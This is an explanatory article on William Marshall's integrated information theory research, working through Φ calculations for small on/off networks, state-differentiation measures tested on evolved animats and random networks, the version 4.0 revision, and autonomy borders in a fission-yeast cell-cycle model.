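# William Marshall on measuring causal power, state differentiation and autonomy in small networks

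## How the causal power of a small network is calculated

William Marshall is a statistician at Brock University in Ontario and a long-standing collaborator of Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, in 2004. According to IIT, a system's experience is identical with the causal power the system has over itself as an irreducible whole. The theory includes a procedure for calculating how much of that power a network has in a given state. Marshall is first author of three papers, from his years in Tononi's department at the University of Wisconsin, that apply this procedure to small networks of on/off elements.

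In *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016) asked whether the variety of a network's states can serve as a proxy for its causal power. According to the contribution statement, Marshall derived the theory, designed the experiment with Tononi, ran it with Jaime Gomez-Ramirez and wrote the draft. In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) looked for the borders of an autonomous system in a model of yeast cell division. Marshall conceived that study with Tononi and Larissa Albantakis and did the analyses with Hyunju Kim. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2016) asked what happens when a group of elements is treated as a single larger element. They posted the preprint in August 2016, and the journal version followed in April 2018. Brock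 University's *Brock-led team explores framework for researching machine consciousness* reports that Marshall, now an associate professor, leads a team with Wisconsin researchers that shared a 2025 essay prize for a proposal to assess machine consciousness with IIT.

All three papers use version 3.0 of the theory, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi set out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). One can use the calculation without accepting the theory's claim about consciousness, and the yeast paper does so. In the paper on state differentiation, Marshall and colleagues call the theory controversial.

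### Why the measure rests on causes

A recording of a system's activity can miss the power the system has over itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of a digital camera. The camera's sensor holds a detailed image for anyone who looks at it, but none of the sensor's light-sensitive cells affects any other, so the image makes no difference to the camera.

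A much smaller network shows the same thing and is used here for the whole calculation. It has two elements, A and B, each either ON (1) or OFF (0). At every time step, A copies B's previous state and B copies A's. Both are OFF now, and without intervention they stay OFF forever, so a record of their states contains only zeros. A second network, in which each element copies only itself, produces the same record if both elements are OFF. Observation alone therefore can't distinguish the two networks. Distinguishing them requires switching A on and checking which element is ON one step later.

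### The transition table

The procedure therefore starts with interventions. One sets the network into each of its possible states and records the probability of each next state:

$$p(s' \mid s)=\Pr(S_{t+1}=s' \mid S_t \text{ set to } s)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the network at time $t$, $s$ is the state the experimenter imposes and $s'$ is a possible successor. For the two pairs all the probabilities are 0 or 1:

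| State imposed (A, B) | Next state if each copies the other | Next state if each copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Every imposed state counts equally, however rarely the network would enter it on its own. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) explain in *PyPhi*, the paper on the group's software for these calculations, that the analysis should capture direct causal links across one time step, and that weighting states by how often they normally occur would mix in earlier influences. The method also assumes that elements affect each other only from one step to the next. If the network is part of a larger one, the method holds the outside elements, called background conditions in IIT, fixed in their present state throughout.

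### What one element constrains

The next question is how much the present state of each part of the network reveals about the network's past and future. IIT considers every subset of elements as a candidate mechanism, and the elements whose past or future it constrains are its purview. Write $m$ for the present state of the candidate and $z$ for a possible state of the purview. For a single element, the distribution over past states comes from Bayes' rule with all past states equally likely beforehand:

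$$p_{\text{cause}}(z \mid m)=\frac{\Pr(m \mid z)}{\sum_{z'}\Pr(m \mid z')}$$

The sum runs over all states $z'$ of the purview. For a candidate with several elements, one multiplies their separate distributions and rescales the product to sum to 1. The distribution over future states, $p_{\text{effect}}(z \mid m)$, is simpler to calculate. It is the distribution of the purview's next state when the candidate is held in state $m$ and everything else is set at random.

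In the copying pair, A is OFF. Since A copies B, B was OFF one step ago with probability 1. Since B copies A, B will be OFF one step from now. A's current state gives no information about A's own state one step ago or one step from now.

To turn this into a number one compares it with the distribution that holds when nothing is known about the present, written with the empty set ∅ in place of $m$:

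$$ci(m)=\text{emd}\big(p_{\text{cause}}(z \mid m),\,p_{\text{cause}}(z \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

This is the cause information, and the effect information $ei(m)$ has the same form with $p_{\text{effect}}$. Here emd is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The work of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the number of elements in which the states differ. Without knowledge of A, B was ON or OFF with probability one half each. Knowing that A is OFF moves half a unit of probability between these two states, which differ in one element, so $ci=0.5$. The effect information is also 0.5.

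A mechanism must have both a cause and an effect inside the system, and the calculation uses the smaller of the two values. Oizumi and colleagues argue for this with two limiting cases. If an element receives input from the system but sends nothing back, it carries information for an outside observer that the system itself can't access. The system also can't control an element that sends it output but receives nothing from it.

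### Cutting a mechanism: φ

So far a large subset could score well just by pooling what its members do separately. To exclude that, one cuts the candidate and its purview into parts, replaces the severed connections with random noise and measures how far the distribution shifts. The cut that does the least damage sets the score:

$$\varphi_{\text{cause}}(m)=\max_{Z}\,\min_{\text{cut}}\,\text{emd}\big(p_{\text{cause}}(z \mid m),\,p^{\text{cut}}_{\text{cause}}(z \mid m)\big)$$

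$$\varphi(m)=\min\{\varphi_{\text{cause}}(m),\,\varphi_{\text{effect}}(m)\}$$

$Z$ ranges over all possible purviews, $p^{\text{cut}}$ is the distribution after the cut, and $\varphi_{\text{effect}}$ is the same quantity for the future. A subset with φ above zero is a mechanism.

For A alone, with B as purview, the only cut severs the link between them and leaves B's two states equally likely. This removes all the information, so φ = 0.5. By symmetry, B also has φ = 0.5. The pair AB has φ = 0 and adds no mechanism. Its $ci$ is 1, because the two elements together determine the past state of the whole network, but cutting the pair into "A with B's past" and "B with A's past" loses no information, since no connection crosses that cut.

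Pairs do count in richer networks. In the standard example from Oizumi and colleagues, A is an OR gate, B an AND gate and C an XOR gate (ON when its two inputs differ), and each takes its inputs from the other two. A is ON, and B and C are OFF. C being OFF implies that A and B were equal one step earlier, with probability one half that both were OFF and one half that both were ON. If we also know that B is OFF, the probabilities become two thirds for both OFF and one third for both ON. Changing the first distribution into the second moves one sixth of the probability across two elements, so φ on the cause side is 1/3. Neither gate alone provides both the equality and the shift toward OFF. A mechanism of two or more elements like this is called a high-order mechanism, and the later papers rely heavily on such mechanisms.

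### Cutting the whole: Φ

The same test then applies one level up. Let $C(s)$ be the set of all mechanisms of the network in state $s$, with their distributions and φ values. Divide the elements into two groups, replace the connections from the first group to the second with noise, leave the reverse connections alone, and work out the mechanisms again. Then

$$\Phi(s)=\min_{\text{cut}}\,D\big(C(s),\,C^{\text{cut}}(s)\big)$$

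where $C^{\text{cut}}(s)$ is the set of mechanisms after the cut and $D$ extends the earth mover's distance to sets of mechanisms. Where a cut destroys a mechanism and leaves no new one to take up its φ, the loss is its φ times the distance of its two distributions from the unconstrained ones.

In the copying pair there are two possible cuts, and they are mirror images. Cut the connection from A to B. A still has a cause, because it still copies B, but it no longer has an effect. B still has an effect and no longer has a cause. Both mechanisms are gone. Each had φ = 0.5 and lay 0.5 from the unconstrained distribution on the cause side and 0.5 on the effect side, so

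$$\Phi = 2 \times 0.5 \times (0.5+0.5)=1$$

This figure matches the one Oizumi and colleagues published for a "photodiode" made of a detector D and a predictor P. P copies D, and D turns ON when at least two of its three inputs (P and two external lights) are ON. With one light on and the other off, D turns ON exactly when P was ON, so D copies P and the device is the copying pair. They report two mechanisms and Φ = 1 in every state of the pair. Φ stays the same because the device is symmetric, but in general it depends on the state. If an AND gate is ON, all its inputs must have been ON a step ago, whereas if it is OFF, only that one combination is ruled out. A silent network can still have Φ above zero, since an element that is OFF but could have been ON constrains its neighbours. Φ also depends on the background, which here is the two lights. With both on, D turns ON whatever P does, so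 the connection from P has no effect and the same calculation gives Φ = 0.

Oizumi and colleagues conclude that the photodiode is conscious, "albeit minimally so". A reader may well take this as a reason to doubt that Φ is identical to experience, but it is not an objection to the arithmetic, which shows that the two elements depend on each other and cannot be separated without loss.

In the pair in which each element copies itself, each element still has φ = 0.5, because its being OFF fixes its own past and future. But a cut from A to B severs nothing and leaves the set of mechanisms unchanged, so Φ = 0 and the pair counts as two separate causal systems. Both this pair and the earlier copying pair can enter all four states, so counting states would not distinguish them either. Mayner and colleagues prove the general rule that Φ is zero for any network that is not strongly connected, which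 means that some element cannot be reached from another by following the arrows. The proof requires only that the distance between identical sets of mechanisms is zero, so it does not depend on using the earth mover's distance, although the value of 1 for the earlier copying pair does.

The last step is to calculate Φ for every set of two or more elements in the network, treating the rest as background, and to keep the set with the highest Φ among those that overlap. The copying pair has only one such set. In the three-gate network, the whole has a higher Φ (1.92) than any of its subsets, and the least damaging cut, from A and B to C, destroys four of its six mechanisms. The yeast paper also considers local maxima, which are sets whose Φ drops if any single element is added or removed, and treats their edges as causal borders.

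### Why the method stops at about ten elements

A network of $n$ elements has $2^n-1$ candidate mechanisms. With eight elements, the relevant number for the yeast model, there are 255 candidates. Each has up to 255 purviews in the past and 255 in the future, and each purview has its own list of cuts. There are 254 one-way cuts of the whole network, and after each one PyPhi by default recalculates all the mechanisms, because a cut can create new ones. It then repeats the calculation for the smaller sets of elements. Mayner and colleagues estimate that the running time is on the order of $n \cdot 53^n$ and that the practical limit is about 10 to 12 elements. On 32 processor cores, rings of three, five and seven majority gates took about 1 second, 16 seconds and 2.75 hours. Sparse networks are faster to analyze because a missing connection lets the program skip many cases.

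The "cut one" approximation is a shortcut that tries only the cuts separating a single element from the rest. For eight elements, that means 16 cuts instead of 254. It reduced the computing time for the seven-gate ring to about 38 minutes. Because it takes the minimum over fewer cuts, it can overstate Φ but never understate it. The yeast study used this approximation. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (2019) found a correlation of 0.99 between the approximate and exact values. This supports using the shortcut to rank networks in general, but gives less support for close comparisons between two particular sets.

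Faster computers would not remove the other obstacle, which is obtaining the transition table. Ten elements need 1,024 rows and thirty need more than a billion, and in a living network, filling in each row requires an experiment that sets all the elements at once. Mayner and colleagues warn that tables derived instead from observed time series such as EEG may violate the method's assumptions. These difficulties make it appealing to use proxies that take less work, such as D1 and D2, the measures of state variety in the 2016 paper, and to study models like the yeast network, whose rules other researchers had already written down.

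### The change to version 4.0

Marshall has since helped revise the theory. *Mechanism Integrated Information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) redefined φ for single mechanisms, replacing the earth mover's distance with a measure called the intrinsic difference. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which Marshall co-authored, extended this change to whole systems and changed the order of the calculation. In version 3.0, the full set of mechanisms has to be found before the whole can be evaluated. In version 4.0, the first step is to find the one past state and the one future state that the system as a whole specifies most strongly. The next is to measure how much of that specification is lost under the least damaging partition. This loss is φs, and the set of units with the highest φs is the system. Its mechanisms and the overlaps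 between them are worked out only after that.

The symbol Φ is still used, but it now means the sum of the φ values of those mechanisms and overlaps. Current work follows this usage. For example, *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* (2026) calculates Φ with PyPhi. In the papers of 2016 to 2018, Φ is the damage done by a cut. Those values cannot be compared with present-day Φ, which is a sum, or with φs, which also measures damage but to a different object and on a different scale.

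## State differentiation as a substitute for integrated information

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, but a recording of brain activity shows at least roughly how many different patterns the brain goes through. The 2016 paper on state differentiation examines whether that variety can be used as a substitute for Φ.

Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998 that consciousness depends on a cluster of neurons that is both tightly bound together and able to enter many different states (Mayner 2023, *Integrated Information Theory*). Several later studies found less varied brain activity in people who had lost consciousness. But the formula for Φ has no term for variety, and until 2016 nobody had worked out how the two are related.

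### Two measures of variety

Marshall and colleagues define two measures for a network of $n$ on/off elements. The first, D1, is the number of states the network can enter in one step from at least one starting state:

$$D_1=\Big|\Big\{s' : \sum_{s}p(s'\mid s)>0\Big\}\Big|$$

The second, D2, adds up the variance of the elements:

$$D_2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(1-u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the probability that element $i$ is ON at the next step if its inputs are set at random. Each term is largest, at 0.25, when the element is equally likely to be ON or OFF.

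A system can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose that A and B both copy A. The pair can then enter only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so D1 is 2 out of a possible 4. But these states differ in both elements, and D2 has its maximum of 0.5. Now suppose that each element ignores the other and comes ON at random once in a hundred steps. All four states can occur, so D1 is 4, while D2 is only about 0.02. D1 counts every possible state, however improbable, so it is a poor measure for noisy systems.

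Both definitions avoid the cuts, which saves a lot of computation. They still use the transition table, so the network must be set into its possible states.

### Why high Φ requires variety

Low D1 limits how much information the present state carries about the past. A state that the network can't enter has no cause, so its cause information is zero. Any other state has cause information of at most $n/2$, so the average over all $2^n$ states is at most $nD_1/2^{n+1}$. In a deterministic network, cause information is reduced further because every unreachable state leaves some other state with an extra possible predecessor. When A and B both copy A, the state (0, 0) could have come from (0, 0) or (0, 1), and its cause information is 0.5. When A and B copy each other, (0, 0) has only one possible predecessor, and its cause information is 1.

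Low $D_2$ likewise limits information about the future. If an element is almost always OFF, one learns little by finding out that it will be OFF. Learning that element $i$ will be ON shifts its distribution by $1-u_i$, which happens a fraction $u_i$ of the time, and learning that it will be OFF shifts it by $u_i$, which happens a fraction $1-u_i$ of the time. The average shift is therefore $2u_i(1-u_i)$. Over all elements, these average shifts add up to $2D_2$, the limit on average effect information.

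The rest follows from how Φ is put together. A network has at most $2^n-1$ mechanisms, each with a φ of at most $n/2$, and a cut that destroys a mechanism costs its φ times the distance of its two distributions from the unconstrained ones. Hence the paper's main theorem, in which the bar means an average over states:

$$\overline{\Phi}\;\le\;(2^n-1)\,\frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{nD_1}{2^{n+1}}+2D_2\right)$$

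For the pair whose elements copy each other, D1 is 4 and D2 is 0.5, so the bound is 3 × 1 × (1 + 1) = 6. The pair whose elements copy themselves has the same D1, D2 and bound, but its Φ is 0, while the first pair's is 1. So a network can have the variety that a high average Φ requires and still have no Φ. Marshall and colleagues make the same point with a network of pure noise, which visits every state and has Φ = 0.

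Φ belongs to a network in a particular state, whereas D1 and D2 describe the whole table. A second theorem is meant to connect the two. It assumes that Φ is proportional to the sum of the φ values, and that the spread of Φ across states becomes negligible relative to the average as the average grows. Almost every state of a network with a large enough average Φ then has a Φ close to that average. This follows from the second assumption alone by Chebyshev's inequality, so the theorem's usefulness depends on whether large networks satisfy that assumption, which nobody can check directly.

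### The animat experiment

The theorem does not establish whether Φ rises with D1 and D2 in integrated networks. To find out, Marshall and colleagues evolved 56 animats, which are small simulated agents with sensors, internal elements and motors. Half had two sensors, four internal elements and two motors, and the other half had three sensors, three internal elements and two motors. A genetic algorithm mutated their wiring over many generations and favoured the animats with the highest Φ in their most common state. The team then calculated D1, D2 and the average Φ exactly for each animat.

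They counted only the internal elements, all of which belonged to the set with the highest Φ. This restriction matters because adding unrelated elements can inflate D1 and D2, but nobody knows which neurons to leave out when measuring a brain.

After adjustment for network size, average Φ had a correlation of 0.668 with D1 and 0.452 with D2. The difference was not statistically significant, and D1 and D2 correlated with each other at 0.91. For work on real brains, the team preferred D2, which needs fewer samples and is less affected by noise.

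The team next dropped the interventions and let stimuli drive the network through its states. They excluded ten animats that received no input from their sensors, which left 46. They fed these animats random input sequences 4,608 steps long and kept the sequence that evoked the most states. On average, the evoked values came within 7.8% of the true D1 and 12.5% of the true D2. Their correlations with average Φ were lower than before, at 0.519 and 0.334. The variety of the sensor states had no significant correlation with Φ (−0.202), so varied input isn't enough without varied states inside the network.

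The team also compared two short sets of stimuli, "blocks" moving across the sensors and single random "points". The set that evoked more distinct states in an animat usually activated more mechanisms too (a correlation of 0.783 for D1). The paper also reports how many animats responded with more states to blocks, to points or to neither, but these counts (34, 15 and 3) are unreliable because they add up to 52 rather than 46.

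Judging by the squared correlations, D1 accounts for about 45% of the variance in average Φ and D2 for about 20%. With stimuli, the figures fall to about 27% and 11%. The relationship is real, but it is a weak basis for estimating the Φ of any individual network. Marshall and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to differences in how integrated the animats are. This is plausible, but D1 and D2 can't detect those differences.

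The theorem doesn't explain the correlation either, because its bound is far too loose. The median average Φ was 1.434 for animats with four internal elements and 1.077 for those with three, whereas the bounds at maximum variety are 120 and 31.5. Even for a four-element network that goes to the same state from every starting point, where D1 is 1, D2 is 0, no element affects any other and Φ is zero, the bound is 3.75, more than twice the median of the four-element animats. The theorem therefore rules out nothing of interest at this size, and the correlation remains an empirical finding. Marshall and colleagues note that no system can reach the bound, because it assumes that cuts destroy all the information in every mechanism and in the whole, and they hope for a tighter one.

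On whether the result generalizes, Marshall and his coauthors see no reason to think that the sample is biased toward a special structure. But they had bred every animat for high Φ. The sample included nothing like the pair of self-copying elements, so the experiment only shows how state differentiation and Φ are related in systems that are already integrated.

### When the substitute can be used

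Marshall and colleagues accept that restriction, and the first of their two conditions is that the system be integrated. A camera fails this condition because its Φ is zero, even though it can enter an enormous number of states. To test for integration, they suggest mapping which elements affect which and checking that the network is strongly connected. For the human cortex, they rely on its dense anatomical and functional connections. This is reasonable up to a point, but wiring alone doesn't guarantee integration. The photodiode in the previous section is wired in a loop, yet its Φ is zero when both lights are on.

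When stimuli are used to evoke the states, the second condition is that the system must be connected to its surroundings, so that the stimuli change what happens inside it. A dreaming brain does not meet this condition, because sleep blocks most sensory signals. Dreams are still rich and varied, and when researchers stimulate the dreaming cortex directly with magnetic pulses, its response is both integrated and varied. But a film shown to a dreamer would evoke few distinct states, so an experimenter who relied on it would badly underestimate the variety of the brain's states.

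Even in a connected system, the choice of stimuli matters. Random input with the highest entropy worked best for the animats but works badly for people. In *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* (2015), Boly, Sasai and colleagues used functional MRI to compare the brain's responses to a film and to television noise. The frames of noise differ as much as the frames of the film, but viewers have the same experience of noise throughout, and their brain responses to it were less varied. The 2016 paper therefore recommends stimuli from the world to which the system has adapted.

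### A test on random networks

In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, André Nilsen, Bjørn Juel and Marshall followed up with networks that had not been selected for Φ. They generated 2,032 random deterministic networks of three to six elements, with no outside input. Each element turned ON if its excitatory inputs outnumbered its inhibitory ones. For 1,981 of these networks, they compared D1, D2 and several other measures with the highest Φ the network reached in any state.

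The rank correlation was 0.827 for D1 and 0.718 for D2, both higher than in the animats. Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure of how poorly a recording compresses that researchers often apply to EEG, reached 0.722. Nilsen and his co-authors think the correlations were higher because these networks used only simple threshold elements, whereas the animats' elements could have any logic. Size may also contribute, because these correlations pool networks of all sizes, whereas the animat study adjusted for size. The average Φ rose from 0.015 in networks of three elements to 0.386 in networks of six, and the number of states available to D1 doubles with each added element.

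Many of the networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Those with 0 were reducible, and those with 1 were typically simple one-way loops, the smallest of which is the mutually copying pair. Without these two groups, the correlation for D1 dropped to 0.703, so part of the original correlation came from the difference between trivial networks and the rest.

The scatter plots are more informative than the coefficients. Networks with low D1 had low Φ, while networks with high D1 had anything from low to high Φ. This fits the idea that variety is necessary but not sufficient for high Φ, and it suggests a modest use for D1 in picking out systems whose Φ is probably low. In networks this small, a single state is a rather unreliable guide to the whole network. The Φ of one randomly chosen state correlated at 0.688 with the peak, and it took 15 states to reach 0.893.

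D1 still can't be used on a brain, because it needs the full transition table and noise would make nearly every state reachable. Measures that work on recordings don't need the full table, but they don't agree well with one another. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six of them on simulated networks of eight elements and found no two that agreed across all their analyses.

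### Evoked variety in people and mice

The group's brain studies use a different kind of measure, the average distance between responses, which resembles D2 more than D1. For *EEG Differentiation Analysis and Stimulus Set Meaningfulness*, Mensen, Marshall and Tononi (2017) recorded EEG from nine men during 400 image presentations each. Seven categories of images showed recognizable things such as animals, cars and food. The other three consisted of coloured noise, overlapping disks and scrambled photographs. The team treated the voltages at all electrodes over 800 milliseconds for each image as one point in a high-dimensional space, and measured the distances between points in the same category.

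The points lay further apart for the recognizable images. Taken individually, six of the nine participants showed a significant difference over all the electrodes. All nine did over a region at the back of the head, but this is less impressive because the team had chosen that region for having the strongest effect. Stronger responses also lie further apart by this measure, and recognizable images evoked stronger responses later on. There was no such difference in strength during the early part of the effect, around 110 milliseconds after the image appeared.

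EEG can't show which cells are responsible, so for *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons* (2022), Mayner, Marshall and colleagues recorded individual neurons in nine mice, at three depths of cortex in each of five visual areas. The mice watched 30-second films, some intact and some scrambled to remove recognizable objects while keeping nearly the same mix of frequencies. Intact films evoked more varied activity only in the upper layers (2/3) of two areas, the anterolateral and the anteromedial. The effect was significant in all six sessions recorded there, but in only three of the other 38. The strength of the neurons' responses mediated roughly 59% of the overall effect, and the rest was independent of it. However, a decoding program could tell intact from scrambled films well above chance using activity from nearly every area and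 layer.

That last contrast is the most interesting part, since it means that the variety of activity reflects something that decoding misses. Neither study could measure Φ, so they don't show whether that something is related to it. Both found that activity is more varied for stimuli that are presumably meaningful to the viewer, but linking this to causal power still depends on the 2016 theorem, the small simulations and the assumption that the cortex is integrated.

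### Variety as what a system leaves open

Marshall and his co-authors have since redefined differentiation and made it part of the measure. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) start from a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can switch it ON or OFF and see that each state leads to a different outcome, but if the unit is left alone in the ON state, it can only stay ON. They argue that it can't make a difference to itself, because from its own perspective there is no alternative.

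They therefore add a requirement to φs, the version 4.0 measure. Let $p$ be the probability that the system in its present state goes to the next state it specifies most strongly, and let $q$ be the probability of that next state when the present state is set at random. Then

$$\text{differentiation}=-\log_2 p,\qquad \text{specification}=p\,\log_2\frac{p}{q}$$

The same two quantities exist for the past, and φs can't be larger than the smallest of the four. For systems of several units, φs also can't exceed the loss under the least damaging partition.

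For a single unit that keeps its state with probability $p$ and switches otherwise, $q$ is one half, and past and future give the same values. No partition is possible, so

$$\varphi_s=\min\{\,p\log_2(2p),\;-\log_2 p\,\}$$

At $p=1$ the unit specifies its next state perfectly but has zero differentiation, while at $p=0.5$ its differentiation is 1 but it specifies nothing. The two curves cross at $p=0.744$, where φs reaches its maximum of 0.427. Mayner and his co-authors consider a system of $n$ units that goes to one favoured state with probability $p$ and otherwise to any other state with equal chance. Setting their two expressions equal gives the $p$ that maximises intrinsic information, which is about 0.60 for two units and 0.34 for six, so larger systems do best when they are less deterministic.

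In a deterministic system the next state is certain, so $-\log_2 p$ is zero and φs is also zero. The mutually copying pair, which had Φ = 1 in version 3.0, now scores zero, as does the self-copying pair. The revised measure therefore no longer distinguishes the two circuits whose difference Φ was supposed to capture.

It also reverses part of the 2016 paper, in which Marshall and colleagues wrote that a mechanism can reach the upper limit of effect information only if the system is deterministic, and counted determinism among the properties of systems with larger Φ. D1 and D2 describe variety across all possible starting states, and a deterministic network can have the maximum of both. The new quantity concerns the alternatives open to the network from its current state, so high D1 and D2 no longer indicate even the potential for a high score. Every random network in the 2019 study was deterministic,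 so all of them would score zero if analysed element by element, and the correlation of 0.827 can't carry over to the revised φs. The yeast model also follows deterministic rules, so it would score zero under the same analysis.

According to Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, differentiation in their sense can arise even when the individual elements do not behave randomly. It can appear when one describes groups of elements as larger units, because many detailed arrangements then correspond to the same overall state and may lead to different outcomes.

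## Finding the borders of an autonomous system in a yeast model

To calculate D1 or D2, one must already know which elements belong to the system. In the yeast paper, Marshall and colleagues use Φ to identify these elements in a model of cell division. They call a system autonomous if it forms a single whole that defines its own borders and maintains them while conditions inside and outside change. Biologists have only one example of life to study, so they cannot easily tell which of its features are universal. The team thinks autonomy is universal to life, and hopes that measuring it could help identify when a chemical system became alive. Keith Farnsworth also uses integrated information to describe autonomous agents in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018), and he too sets aside what IIT says about consciousness.

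A cell constantly exchanges matter and signals with its surroundings, so a recording shows the two changing together without showing which one caused a given change. Marshall and colleagues conclude that dynamics alone can't separate a living thing from its environment, and that one has to intervene. This is right about recordings but too strong for a model whose rules are known. The Φ calculation needs only the transition table, which for a deterministic network is a complete map of the dynamics. Walker, Kim and Davies had applied IIT to the same yeast network in *The Informational Architecture Of The Cell* (2015) and noted that such a map "captures the entirety of the global causal structure". The 2017 paper adds a way to search the map for borders.

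### The model

Davidich and Bornholdt (2008), in *Boolean Network Model Predicts Cell Cycle Sequence of Fission Yeast*, reduced the control of cell division to a network of on/off proteins. They used the known activating and inhibiting reactions but left out their speeds and strengths. Their version has ten elements, one of which, Start, signals that the cell is large enough to divide. Marshall and colleagues drop Start and keep the other nine, which gives 512 possible states. Each element follows a threshold rule:

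$$S_i(t+1)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_j a_{ij}S_j(t)>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{if } \sum_j a_{ij}S_j(t)<\theta_i\\ S_i(t) & \text{if the two are equal}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is +1 if protein $j$ activates protein $i$, −1 if $j$ inhibits $i$, and 0 if there is no connection. The threshold $\theta_i$ is 0 for all elements except Cdc2/13 (−0.5) and Cdc2/13\* (0.5). Cdc2/13 therefore turns ON unless something inhibits it, while Cdc2/13\* turns ON only if its activators outnumber its inhibitors.

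Once the input protein SK is ON, the network runs through nine states that match the phases of cell division: growth (G1), DNA copying (S), a second gap (G2) and mitosis (M).

| State | Proteins that are ON | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SK, Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 | G1 |
| 2 | Wee1 | G1/S |
| 3 | Cdc2/13, Wee1 | G2 |
| 4 | Cdc2/13, Cdc25 | G2 |
| 5 | Cdc2/13, Cdc2/13\*, Cdc25 | G2/M |
| 6 | Cdc2/13, Cdc2/13\*, Slp1, Cdc25 | G2/M |
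| 7 | Slp1, Cdc25, PP | M |
| 8 | Ste9, Rum1, Wee1, PP | M |
| 9 | Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 | G1 |

The ninth is a resting state, in which the network stays until SK turns ON again. The network ends up there from 378 of the 512 starting states, or 74%. Davidich and Bornholdt found that in random networks with the same numbers of activating and inhibiting links, the most common end state attracts only about 40% of starting states on average. They also flipped single proteins during the sequence, and the network still reached the resting state in 81 of 100 cases.

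SK sends signals to the other proteins but receives none from them, so it can't be part of an integrated system. Marshall and colleagues therefore analyse the other eight and treat SK as background. This leaves the second state undefined. Ste9 and Rum1 are OFF in that state because SK was ON one step earlier, but the method holds SK at its present value, OFF. With SK OFF, no state of the eight proteins leads to the second state, so it has no cause inside the system.

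### Mechanisms in the resting state

In the resting state, the eight proteins form 49 of 255 possible mechanisms. Each protein is a mechanism by itself, with an average φ of 0.21. The 41 high-order mechanisms are weaker, averaging 0.05. One of the stronger high-order mechanisms is the pair Cdc2/13 and PP (φ = 0.15), which jointly constrains the past of Ste9, Rum1 and Slp1 and the future of Ste9 and Rum1.

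Other researchers had identified a "control kernel" of four proteins: Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 and Cdc25. If an experimenter holds these four at their resting values, the network reaches the resting state from every starting point. However, the four together do not form a mechanism (φ = 0), and individually they appear in about as many mechanisms as the other proteins do. They differ from the other proteins in how many mechanisms constrain them. Of the 49 mechanisms, 42 constrain the future of at least one control protein, and only 30 constrain the future of at least one of the others (p = 0.029).

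The update rule gives a simpler explanation of why these four matter, and it doesn't require calculating any φ. They are the only proteins that keep their present state when their inputs cancel out, so they hold the network's memory. The model's twelve resting states differ only in which of the four are ON, so fixing the four determines where the network comes to rest.

Marshall and colleagues also held each protein at its resting value, one at a time. Holding Cdc2/13, Ste9 or Rum1 increased the number of starting states that lead to the resting state, holding SK made no difference, and holding any of the other five reduced the number. Unlike the control kernel, Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 form a joint mechanism, with φ = 0.15. Its most probable effect is to put the control proteins into their resting values, which the team describes as self-regulation.

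By the update rule, if the rest of the network is random, the trio gives the four control proteins a 32% chance of being in the right combination one step later, compared with about 2% if the trio is random too. This is a large increase, but the four proteins are still more likely to be in some other combination. Part of the effect comes from Ste9 and Rum1, which belong to both groups and keep themselves ON.

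### The borders

Only five sets of proteins have Φ above zero in the resting state, and three of these are local maxima. The full set of eight proteins has the highest value, 0.431. The set of six that leaves out Slp1 and PP has Φ = 0.001. The third is the same trio of Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1, with Φ = 0.090. The trio works as a switch. Cdc2/13 turns ON only if Ste9 and Rum1 are both OFF, and each of those two can stay ON only while Cdc2/13 is OFF, so in the resting state each side of the switch keeps the other unchanged.

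The team then repeated the analysis along the division sequence. All eight proteins together are a local maximum of Φ in each of the eight defined states, although the number of high-order mechanisms varies from 10 in the first state to 111 in the fourth. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that the system maintains a border as it changes.

However, the outer border was almost certain to fall here. The only element left to add is SK, which can't belong to any integrated set, so the border lies where Davidich and Bornholdt stopped adding proteins that receive feedback. The calculation could still have selected a smaller set over all eight, and it does so in one state outside the sequence, where only SK is ON and the only local maximum contains six proteins. So the wiring alone doesn't guarantee the result, but a real test of border-finding would need a model that includes much of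 the system's surroundings.

Marshall and colleagues say much the same. Their network is a coarse model of one part of a cell, and it has no membrane. They want to know whether, in a model of the whole cell, the membrane would fall inside the causal border, as biologists usually assume, or would be a background condition that merely helps the system exist.

The model's elements also correspond only roughly to individual proteins. SK stands for three protein complexes and Wee1 for two enzymes, while Cdc2/13 and Cdc2/13\* are two activity levels of one complex. In a quarter of the 512 states, the high level is ON and the moderate level is OFF. This never happens in the division sequence and is hard to interpret biologically, yet the Φ calculation weights those states the same as any others.

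The "cut one" shortcut is exact for the trio, because every cut of three elements separates one from the other two. For six or eight elements it can overstate Φ, so a value as small as 0.001 might really be zero.

### The same sequence without integration

The paper's most important comparison is with the backbone, a pared-down version of the network that other researchers found by searching for the smallest set of connections that still reproduces the division sequence. The backbone goes through the same states as the full network, but its Φ is zero. Its largest integrated part has six proteins and is a local maximum in only three of the eight defined states. In each of them, this part contains six single-protein mechanisms and no high-order ones. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a system can perform its function without being integrated as a whole, so a primitive chemical system might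 work perfectly well without being autonomous.

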